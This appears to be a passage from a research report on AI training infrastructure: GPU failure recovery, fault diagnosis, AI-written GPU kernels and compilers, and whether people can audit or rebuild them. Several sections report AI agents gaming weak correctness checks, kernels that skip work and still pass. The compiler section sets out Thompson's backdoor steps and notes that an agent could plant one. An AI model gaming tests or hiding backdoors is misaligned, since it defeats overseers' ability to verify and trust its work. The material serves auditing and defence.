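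Meta has run into this problem. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes even after a lot of optimisation, which leaves as few as 8 useful minutes out of 18, or 44%. Part of the delay came from Meta's version of the communication library NCCL, which needed 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000.

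They solve this by training several complete copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU breaks, only its copy stops. That copy fetches a checkpoint from GPUs in the other copies while they carry on with the current step. At the end of the step, the copies add their gradients together, with the recovering copy contributing zero. It then applies the same sum as the others and ends up with the same weights.

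NCCL requires a fixed list of participants, so Meta's engineers had to write their own all-reduce, in which CPUs track the participants and GPUs only move data. On 98,000 GPUs, they measured a stall of 3 minutes instead of 10. They estimate that this raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. They tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

### Finding the machine at fault

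As saving gets faster, diagnosis takes up more of the recovery time, according to *SCOUT* (2026). Crashes are the easiest to diagnose because they usually leave an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Most of those jobs were presumably far smaller than a flagship run. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents were explicit failures, which ByteDance's software typically noticed within about a minute and traced to a machine in 2 to 15 minutes.

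A hang produces no error message. One chip fails to join a data exchange, the others wait for it, and NCCL may not time out for 30 minutes or more. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, compares what all the processes are doing. Most will be waiting at the same line of code, so the few that stopped elsewhere are suspect. ByteRobust then removes the whole pipeline group they belong to, typically eight machines in a run on 9,600 GPUs, even though only one or two are likely to be faulty.

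This restarts the run before anyone knows what went wrong. In one case the system removed six machines at once, and several days of testing then showed that two of them had defective cores.

A slow machine is hard to spot because it slows all the others equally. Meta's tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time communicating. If most GPUs finish their calculations in 18 seconds and one takes 20, the others wait two seconds for it, and that wait counts as communication time. The slow GPU doesn't wait, so its communication appears fastest. The tool also traces hangs. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

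Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to find. A corrupted gradient goes into the shared sum and affects every copy of the model within one step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied such faults under controlled conditions in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some faults looked like harmless numerical noise, while others caused a spike in the loss or permanently changed the weights. They got good results by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

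Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only about 70% of these faults at ByteDance. If the other tests also miss the fault, ByteRobust replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay uses six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong. The second puts every sixth machine in the same group, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Only machine 13 was in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault recurs in both replays.

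ByteDance needed the replay for only about 1% of failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine that had failed a live check fixed 33%, and retrying fixed 23%.

### What operators have reported since 2022

The most detailed early record is the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 A100s and described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). In two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced over 100 machines. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the suspicious ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They estimate that at least 70 more restarts happened automatically. If each GPU failed once per 50,000 hours, a cluster of that size would have had about 29 failures in those two months.

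Two years later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported on 54 days of training with 16,384 H100s. Besides 47 planned interruptions, there were 419 unexpected ones:

| Cause | Interruptions |
| --- | --- |
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

GPU faults therefore made up 64% of the total. (Meta gives 58.7%, but that doesn't match its own counts.) Only three of the interruptions, or one every 18 days on average, needed significant manual work. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the engineers had few chances to practise.

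Later reports give even higher shares of useful time:

| Run | Accelerators | Useful time | What people still did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 992 | 52–59% | At least 35 restarts |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | Over 90% | Three major interventions in 54 days |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Found the causes of faults after the restart |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Investigated numerical faults for hours or days |

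The figure for OPT is an estimate of uptime by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. The companies reported the other figures themselves, and nobody outside has checked them. The companies may also measure useful time differently, so the table shouldn't be used to rank them. But together with the sharp fall in manual restarts, the figures are convincing evidence that operators automated most routine recovery between 2022 and 2025.

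### Decisions left to people

In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions came from numerical faults or silent corruption. Engineers often had to investigate these by hand, and they traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

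The engineers also built a test that repeats the same training steps on a server and compares the results. Fast kernels can add numbers in a different order each time, so to get identical results from healthy servers, they had to turn off FlashAttention's optimisations and make Nvidia's cuDNN library use algorithms that always give the same answer.

A loss spike is harder to interpret than a crash, because bad data, a code change, a faulty chip or rounding can each cause one. Operators can help narrow down the cause by going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the steps. If the spike returns at the same place, the data or the code is more likely the cause, and they can skip that batch or undo the change. If it doesn't return, they have to decide whether a chip is faulty or the spike happened by chance.

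OPT's engineers usually lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints using two warning signs, a collapse in the multiplier that keeps small 16-bit gradients from rounding to zero and a jump in the size of the last layer's outputs. They also tried a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) but gave up on it when progress stalled. Meta reported few loss spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene because of divergence. Better recipes seem to have removed much of this work, although Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra still diverged in 2026.

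Engineers also cause failures by changing the code during a run. ByteDance's new kernels and other improvements raised the efficiency of two long runs to 1.25 and 1.58 times their starting levels. But in one month of its large jobs, 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from the engineers' own code and the other 21 from the infrastructure. Wan and colleagues give the example of a kernel that mishandles sequences of different lengths. ByteRobust can automatically return to the previous version of the code, but engineers still have to find the bug.

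Automatic checks may also miss a fault that doesn't interrupt the run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 H100s. Within hours, training slowed sharply. The storage system had been moving training data to slower storage, so the team copied the data to every machine and kept a spare machine with its own copy. Training still slowed from time to time, even on a single machine, which ruled out most hardware faults. The cause was a data loader whose index grew with the planned length of the run, so short trials had barely shown the problem.

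After a trillion tokens, the loss was falling smoothly, but the model scored worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team suspected tensor parallelism, which the predecessor hadn't used, so they trained a small model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. The GPUs that shared each matrix had all started from the same random seed, which made the parts of the matrix too alike, and the team fixed this with a few lines of code.

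Hugging Face then restarted the run rather than continue from the flawed start, throwing away a trillion tokens of training out of a planned 11 trillion. This cost about $63,000 at the GPU price assumed earlier. For a frontier model, the same decision could cost many millions. The team found the fault because it had saved the previous model's intermediate results and had tested nearly every other difference between the two models.

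### What people outside the largest companies know

Operators of smaller clusters already know much of this. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches checkpointing and automatic restarts to supercomputer users, using lessons from its own machines, including Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training on thousands of Aurora's GPUs. The team always keeps two checkpoints, because a failure during a save can corrupt the one being written.

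*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. During saves, the cluster's storage reached only 16% of its maximum write speed because requests queued up on the way to it, so faster storage would have helped little.

The tools are also spreading. When the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the Salamandra models, someone had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). In *Preventing Lost Progress During AI Training Failures with Resilient Infrastructure*, NVIDIA advertises automatic restarts and hang detection as part of its software. PyTorch includes the recorder that Meta used to diagnose hangs in Llama 3's training.

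Outsiders have much less experience with faults that appear only at the largest sizes. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) notes that reproducing such a fault sometimes ties up an entire production cluster. The paper proposes emulating a large run on a few GPUs, which could let more people study these faults. Published reports also help, but they mostly describe faults already solved. People carry some of the remaining knowledge between organizations. Two of the Meta paper's authors list other AI companies as their employers, and a third is also at Ohio State University.

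### Agents watching and repairing runs

Most of the automation described so far follows rules that people wrote. ByteRobust is about 40,000 lines of ordinary code, and its published design contains no language model. A company that distrusted its AI agents could keep using such a system, as long as it still had engineers who could maintain it.

Researchers have begun to give agents part of the work. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, reports that they have tested language models at diagnosing real incidents in AI clusters, but have not tested the repairs that should follow. The survey also describes ASAP, a group of agents that works out whether arithmetic, memory or communication is slowing down a TPU training job and proposes a different way to split the model.

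Agents have been tested on faults in ordinary cloud software. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that succeeded on 66.3% of 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. On 63 tasks with unfamiliar faults, a small model the team had trained averaged 42.9% per attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 41.3%. Newer models would probably do better, but trying five repairs on a live run is risky. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, ten idle minutes on 100,000 GPUs cost about $42,000, and a repair that damages the model without stopping the run could cost far more.

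Anthropic reports that Claude traced crashes in tens of thousands of jobs to a debugging flag, which suggests that agents inside companies can already do more than these tests show. But this is a single success that the company chose to publish. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude names the wrong cause, and an operator would need to know that before letting Claude change a run unsupervised.

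## Whether people can still audit AI-written kernels and compilers

An operator learns within minutes whether an agent's repair has restarted a training run. A faulty kernel can go unnoticed for much longer, because it usually runs without an error message and returns plausible numbers. Developers usually begin an audit by testing the kernel.

### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a kernel gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of inputs. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding it needs about 30,000 tests. A company that runs the kernel a billion times a day would get 100,000 wrong answers a day.

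The formula only works if the test inputs resemble the real ones. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If every test input is positive, a kernel that leaves ReLU out gives the right answer every time, and more tests with positive inputs won't reveal the error.

An author who wants to hide a change can also choose how likely a random test is to expose it. If a kernel misbehaves only when one particular 64-bit value appears in its input, a tester who tries a million random values a second for a year has about a two-in-a-million chance of finding it.

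Rounding makes testing harder still. Even correct kernels can differ slightly in their rounding, so a test has to allow some error. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for AI-written kernels, accepts an output y when the right answer is r if

|y − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

KernelBench's error tolerance allows an error of about 1% when the right answer is 100, but an error ten times as large as the answer when the right answer is 0.001. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a KernelBench task that applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

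Harsher tests help up to a point, but they can also reject correct kernels. A correct kernel failed when Du and colleagues tested it on sums of 4,096 products with mixed signs and multiplied the inputs by 300. The positive and negative terms nearly cancelled, leaving a small answer with a comparatively large rounding error. Their reconstruction of a published random-testing method rejected correct kernels 107 times for this reason.

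### Benchmarks and the kernels that beat them unfairly

Researchers at Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence Lab released KernelBench in early 2025. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models. Each task supplies PyTorch code, and an AI system has to write a faster replacement. *KernelBench* describes GPU programming as having "strong verification mechanisms", because anyone can run a kernel on random inputs and compare the results with PyTorch's. The standard check uses five random inputs. If a fault affects one input in ten, five tests will miss it about 59% of the time.

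In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent system that writes kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of these 250 tasks, and that some ran at least 50 times as fast. Sakana also released over 17,000 kernels that it called verified. Within days, other programmers found that some of the most impressive kernels had exploited weaknesses in the evaluation, and Sakana withdrew the affected claims.

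Weak checks matter more when developers use them for training. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels, scoring each kernel −1 if it failed the check, 1 if it passed but was slow, and up to 3 if it passed and was fast. They cite Sakana's problem and took precautions, such as locking the test scripts so the agent couldn't edit them, but they still tested kernels on five random inputs. A fast kernel that skips part of the work and still passes scores higher than a slow one that does all of it, so training makes such shortcuts more likely.

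By July 2026 Azalia Mirhoseini, one of KernelBench's creators, had helped researchers at Meta build a stricter version. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each kernel must pass on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The researchers also let PyTorch use the TF32 number format, which speeds up matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips and which most users would turn on. GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones.

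The slower baseline had exaggerated the speedups more often than cheating had. The baseline alone affected 21% of the tasks, while the hidden tests alone affected 12%. The models had to write each kernel without seeing any test results, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that can measure and revise their kernels. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch already uses tensor cores, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains of operations.

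Zhang and colleagues then had two AI models read the 453 kernels that had passed every test and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and human reviewers judged four of them to be cheats and two legitimate. One of the four paired the numbers in a table with the wrong targets. It still passed because the task asked only for the average of about a billion entries, and with random data that average comes out almost the same either way. Zhang and colleagues call this a deliberate shortcut, but it could also have been an ordinary indexing mistake, so an auditor can see that the line is wrong without knowing why the model wrote it.

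### Planting faults to measure the tests

Sul and Ré's proposal to trust the tests instead of the code depends on how many faults the tests miss. Du and colleagues measured this in September 2026 using mutation analysis. They took correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and made one small change at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a barrier, to produce 10,303 faulty versions. For 7,384 of them, they found at least one valid input that exposed the fault, so a good enough test could have caught it.

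KernelBench's standard check missed 1,248, or about one in six. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | A minus instead of a plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning | Ties broken the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The end of a row left out | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | A missing barrier | 27.8% |
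| Precision | A total kept in 16 bits instead of 32 | 78.6% |

The check is better at catching mistakes that any programmer might make than those that take low-level knowledge to recognise. It misses boundary faults, like the one in the earlier example of rows with 4,100 numbers, because the test sizes divide evenly into tiles. It can also miss the absence of a barrier, which causes an error only when threads run in an unlucky order, and most losses of precision fall within the tolerance.

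The stricter check in KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults. Slightly over half of the gain came from a tighter tolerance and the rest from the hidden inputs. The check keeps input sizes fixed because Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one size. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a company whose users send texts of different lengths also needs to test other sizes.

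Choosing tests well worked much better than adding more. Du and colleagues detected 98% of the faults using one ordinary random input and one input picked for the task. They also detected 95% of faults that they had not used when picking inputs. The whole study took about 30 GPU-hours, or $75 at the price assumed earlier, so cost does not justify weak tests.

These results come from simple kernels that an AI model wrote for the study. The kernels don't use tensor cores or overlap loads with arithmetic, so they can't contain many of the faults that a fast modern kernel can. The preprint's appendix also lists 120 rules for making faults, while its main text counts 124. Du and colleagues say their method can compare tests but can't certify a kernel as correct.

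This makes claims of perfect scores look weaker. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* and *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a system Meta uses to write kernels for its production recommendation models, both report 100% correctness on all 250 KernelBench tasks. If these scores rest on the benchmark's own check, they show only that each kernel passed on five random inputs. Du and colleagues found that on two of the 250 tasks, even PyTorch's own answer falls outside the permitted error when compared with a more precise calculation, so passing those tasks does not show that a kernel is correct.

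Testing only the output of a whole model is even weaker, because later layers can hide an error from an earlier one. About 90% of the planted faults got past the standard check in the image-recognition network VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which rescales its numbers more often. Some of these faults may have been impossible to detect. Engineers should therefore test a kernel separately as well as inside the model.

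### Kernels for real workloads

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that Alibaba built from workloads recorded on its own clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. The benchmark covers 30 operations in 440 sizes. Each operation is weighted by the computing time it uses, so attention alone makes up 36% of the score. The best of six coding agents reached 10.7% of the speed the hardware would allow, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used.

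The agents were supposed to write kernels in FlyDSL, a language from AMD, but they often submitted code that called PyTorch's existing operations, and many of the correct answers came from those calls. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests, but its use of FlyDSL was only 43.8%. This fallback doesn't harm a model's users, but no test of outputs will reveal it because the output is correct. A manager who sees only the pass rate may wrongly conclude that agents can replace the company's kernel writers.

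Agents have also beaten experts at one of the hardest kernels. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on attention for Nvidia's B200 for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. On causal attention, the final kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN. On non-causal attention with shorter texts, the differences were within measurement noise.

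The agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so it built on the work of the experts it beat. The results also cover only the forward pass, at a few sizes the agent had used during its search. Chen and colleagues gave a score of zero to any version whose output didn't match a reference implementation, a check that has the gaps described above. But they also analysed the finished kernel and explained what made it fast, including how it divides registers between groups of threads. So people at the company that designed the chip, at least, can evidently still understand such a kernel.

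Amazon's agents write kernels faster than a person can audit them, according to *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team ran over a thousand agents at once on the 235 problems of SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark. On November 11, 2026, Amazon's kernels ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards. The median kernel is about 7,000 lines long, and 94% of the kernels contain PTX.

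The team uses layers of automatic checks instead, and doesn't let the agents decide what counts as correct. A kernel has to match the reference on every official size, then on other sizes and extreme values, and must not access memory that it shouldn't. Other checks look for kernels that run faster by skipping work. The agents found ways to cheat during the search, and the team added checks to stop them. One kernel passed at every size but overflowed on extreme values, so the team replaced it with a version that ran less than a third as fast. A person approves each release, but approving it doesn't mean reading all 7,000 lines.

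Other companies are automating validation too. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes agents that write kernels and carry out what the company calls rigorous validation.

### A compiler written by agents

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tested whether agents could write a compiler, which has to work correctly on programs its authors have never seen. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without internet access and wrote a 100,000-line C compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game *Doom*. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

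The compiler also had serious faults. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. It couldn't produce compact enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it called GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for that part. The programs it built ran slower than those GCC built with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else. Newer models would probably get further.

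Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. When the agents tried to build Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug, so he used GCC as a trusted reference. His script compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If Linux then failed to start, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. The method requires a second compiler that works. GCC has decades of use behind it for C, but the maker of a new accelerator may have nothing comparable.

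At least one expert did read the code. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and runs Modular, published a review, *The Claude C Compiler*, 13 days after Carlini's announcement (Lattner, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison describes him as generally impressed, and says one of his points is that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation (Willison, 2026). A specialist can therefore judge the design of such a compiler fairly quickly. Reading every line would take much longer. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 12 weeks to read 100,000 lines.

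### When the source code is clean and the compiler isn't

Even a careful reading of a compiler's source code can miss a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Most compilers for C are themselves written in C or a related language, so people use an existing copy of the compiler to build the next one. Thompson described an attack in three steps:

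1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Build the compiler once, then delete both changes from the source.

The compiled program still contains both changes even though the source is now clean, and every compiler built with it inherits them. An agent that maintained a company's compiler could do the same thing and would need to succeed only once.

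David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a method he called diverse double-compiling to detect the attack. Suppose an auditor has the compiler's source code, S, and a suspect compiled copy, A, supposedly made by compiling S with itself. The auditor compiles S with a different compiler, T, to get a new compiler, B. Because T generates different machine code, B won't look like A, but it should behave as S prescribes. The auditor then compiles S again with B and compares the result with A.

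If A has not been tampered with, A and B follow the same rules, so they should turn S into the same file, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's changes, the files will differ, because B does not have them. Wheeler showed in his 2009 doctoral thesis that this test works on GCC.

To check a compiler for hidden changes by rebuilding it with a second compiler and comparing the results, an auditor needs the complete source code and the original build settings. The compiler being checked must produce the same output every time. The second compiler can be slow, but it must be able to compile the source and must not contain the same hidden changes. Outsiders can't apply this check to Nvidia's `ptxas` because they don't have its source. A match proves only that the finished compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source for backdoors.

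Agents could make the check less work by writing T, the second compiler it requires. But GCC is now written in C++, as is LLVM, which Triton's compiler depends on, so a C compiler like Carlini's can't compile either of them. And if the same AI model had written both compilers used in the check, it could have put the same change in each, and the check might not detect it.

Pistillo and colleagues' misalignment cycle resembles Thompson's attack, since each AI model passes its hidden goals on to the next. Wheeler's method can't detect this because a trained model has no readable source code to recompile.

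### Four remedies and the skills they need

| Remedy | What a good result shows | What people still have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the code | An expert understood it and found nothing wrong | Know kernels or compilers well, and have the time |
| Independent reimplementation | Two versions agree on the inputs tried | Write or commission the other version, and explain any differences |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification for every input covered | Write the specification and notice what it leaves out |
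| Review by another AI | The reviewer reported no fault | Measure how much it misses, and judge its reports |

Reading the code is the slowest way to audit it, and the only one that requires an expert to understand the whole program. At 200 lines an hour, one of Amazon's 7,000-line kernels would take 35 hours to read. If that length is typical, reading all 235 kernels would take one person nearly five years. A company could do this for a few important kernels, but not for every new version.

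The studies described here measure tests and AI judges, not expert readers, so it is unclear how many faults an expert would find. Pistillo and colleagues propose a test of human reviewers, which could use Du and colleagues' faulty kernels. About 100 of them would be enough to estimate the experts' success rate to within 10 percentage points, and 100 correct kernels would show how often the experts raise false alarms. These kernels average about 230 lines, so the test would take one expert six weeks, or ten experts three days.

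An independent version is most useful when its mistakes differ from the original's. If two kernels each fail on one input in 10,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will fail on the same input only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Two copies of one AI model are likely to have even more in common than those students did.

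When two versions disagree, someone also has to find out which is wrong, or whether the difference is only rounding. Anthropic's engineers needed detailed knowledge of TPUs to do this with the missing token. But a company that suspects sabotage can just use the independent version. A short, slow kernel that a person wrote and understands costs more to run, but the company may accept the extra cost for a safety evaluation.

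Formal proof avoids the problem of rare inputs because it covers every input. GPUVerify, a research tool from 2012, could prove that a kernel has no data races. A data race occurs when one thread reads or writes a value while another is changing it. Any race involves two threads, so the tool only has to prove that two arbitrarily chosen threads cannot conflict, instead of checking every combination of thousands of threads, which would be infeasible.

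Proving that a kernel computes the right result used to take a specialist a great deal of work, and agents now do much of it. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) presents proven implementations of all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench. Agents wrote almost all of the code, using a framework called Kuiper. These tasks are much simpler than a 7,000-line kernel for a B200, but the result is promising because people don't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof. A proof checker, which is a much smaller program, accepts or rejects it. People still have to make sure that the agent hasn't made the checker skip anything, as happened with the Nanvix proofs.

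A proof about a kernel's source code also doesn't cover what `ptxas` or the chip does with that code. A program can prove that a tiled sum equals an ordinary sum in exact arithmetic, but the two can differ in BF16, so the specification has to state how much error is acceptable. An ordinary error limit would have let through the FlashAttention fault that made training runs diverge. To write a specification that rules out such faults, someone has to know that small errors in the same direction can matter.

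AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but they often disagree. Of the 453 kernels in Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but both flagged only six. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly mishandled unusual values. The eight that only Claude flagged simplified the mathematics incorrectly but happened to stay within the tolerance. A company that rejected kernels only when both models flagged them would have accepted all eight. Zhang and colleagues don't report having people check the 405 kernels that neither model flagged, so the study can't show how many faults both missed.

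The two models that reviewed the kernels had also written some of them. GPT-5.5 wrote one of the four confirmed cheats and Claude Sonnet wrote another, and each flagged its own. This is weak evidence against the worry that AI reviewers will overlook their own faults. But the four cheats were drawn from the kernels that both models flagged, so they couldn't include any that a model wrote and then failed to flag.

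AI models can also help by designing tests. Du and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for inputs that would expose 1,154 faults that the standard check had missed. When the model was warned only that tests can miss subtle bugs, its inputs caught 43% of them. When the researchers also told it which kinds of fault tend to escape and how large the inputs could safely be, its inputs caught 61%, though it had more attempts. Showing it examples of the actual faults worked slightly less well (57%), apparently because it concentrated on those examples.

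A company can measure an AI reviewer in the same way, by planting faults, provided the reviewer doesn't recognise the test and behave differently. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and people who have spent years debugging kernels are likely to think of more kinds.

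## Whether people could rebuild the stack without AI

A company that can't trust a kernel or compiler after an audit has to replace it. If it doesn't trust its agents either, people have to write the replacement. How hard that is depends mostly on how much software they can still take from elsewhere, and on how large a model they need to train:

| What they rebuild | What people write | What they can still use |
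| --- | --- | --- |
| A small model on vendor libraries | The model and the program that trains it | Vendors' kernels, libraries, compiler, driver and firmware |
| A small model with new low-level code | The kernels and communication code as well | A vendor's compiler, driver and firmware |
| A frontier model from scratch | All the software, for many thousands of accelerators | The chips, but no vendor or AI-written software |

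### Small models written by hand

In April 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, started llm.c, which trains the language model GPT-2 in C and CUDA without PyTorch. By late May it had about 4,000 lines and could train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 on eight A100s (Willison, 2024, *28th May 2024*). That summer it trained the full-size GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*), so Karpathy and a few volunteers took about three months to reach that point. AI can't have written much of the code, because today's coding agents did not exist yet.

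They wrote many of the kernels themselves but relied on Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL. A version for ordinary processors needs no accelerator software, but it is too slow to train the model properly.

Karpathy's next project, nanochat, came out in October 2025 and covers everything from training to a chat page in a web browser. It has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python on top of PyTorch (Willison, *nanochat*). Training takes four hours on eight H100s, costs about $100, and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. In the sample run, the model solved under 8% of the GSM8K maths problems. Karpathy compared such models to "very young children" (Fortune, 2025).

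Karpathy said he wrote nanochat "basically entirely" by hand, with autocomplete, in an exchange copied on Hacker News. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the code was too unlike their training data. Autocomplete is also a form of AI help, but a programmer at his level could do without it.

By January 2026, nanochat could train a model in about three hours for $73 that beat the original GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests (Willison 2026, *31st January 2026*). An April copy of the project's leaderboard on Mintlify puts the time below three hours. OpenAI's 2019 run took a week on 32 TPUs and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits the improvement to newer chips, better data and better training methods, but also to FlashAttention-3 and `torch.compile`. Low-level experts wrote those two, so part of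 the improvement is due to their work, and a team that had to replace it would be slower.

The clearest case of someone writing new kernels without AI is a GPT-2 trainer in Mojo, Modular's programming language. *Llm.🔥* describes how the programmer, ulmentflam, wrote all the kernels and training code for both Nvidia and Apple chips without a language model. ulmentflam also worked out the backward pass on paper, in about 1,470 lines of mathematical notation. The job took nearly four weeks instead of the planned two. AI did help with the tests and later tuning. ulmentflam could also check the work against llm.c, an existing implementation, and anyone rebuilding a known model would have a similar advantage.

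Other people have replaced communication code, but they were experts at large companies. DeepSeek's DeepEP and the all-reduce that Meta's engineers wrote for 100,000 GPUs both do work that NCCL would otherwise do.

### tinygrad, from the framework down to the driver

tinygrad replaces more of the stack than any of these projects. George Hotz, a programmer who blogs as geohot, began it in October 2020, and a company of six people now develops it. The project page, tiny corp's *tinygrad*, lists a library for defining and training models and a compiler that merges operations and generates code for the chip. In *Five years of tinygrad* (geohot, 2025), he counts 18,935 lines excluding tests, and says they include drivers for AMD's GPUs. He also says tinygrad outperforms PyTorch on many workloads, but gives no measurements.

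Six people working on it for all five years would have put in 30 person-years. The true figure is uncertain because the company was smaller at first and volunteers also contributed. Hotz expects perhaps five more years of work.

Much of the time spent on tinygrad went into making the code small. Hotz argues that most software exists to stay compatible with other software or to work around its faults, so a rebuild with one clear purpose can leave most of it out. He says tinygrad is a thousandth the size of the usual stack. This is a good reason not to judge a rebuild by the millions of lines it would replace. But some workarounds deal with faults in the chips, and a team that leaves them out may have to rediscover those faults. Even tinygrad grew by 30% in under six months, from the 14,556 lines that Hotz reported in *can tinygrad win* (geohot, 2025).

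| Project | Who wrote it | What it still relied on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| llm.c | Karpathy and a few volunteers | Nvidia's compiler, cuBLAS, NCCL, driver and firmware; cuDNN is optional |
| nanochat | Mostly Karpathy | PyTorch and everything PyTorch uses on Nvidia's chips |
| The Mojo trainer | One programmer | Modular's compiler and the chip makers' drivers and firmware |
| tinygrad on AMD | A company of six, with volunteers | LLVM and AMD's firmware |

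In December 2025 the company behind tinygrad was only beginning to remove LLVM from it. Without LLVM, tinygrad would need only Python on the computer that controls the GPU, though the GPU would still run AMD's closed firmware.

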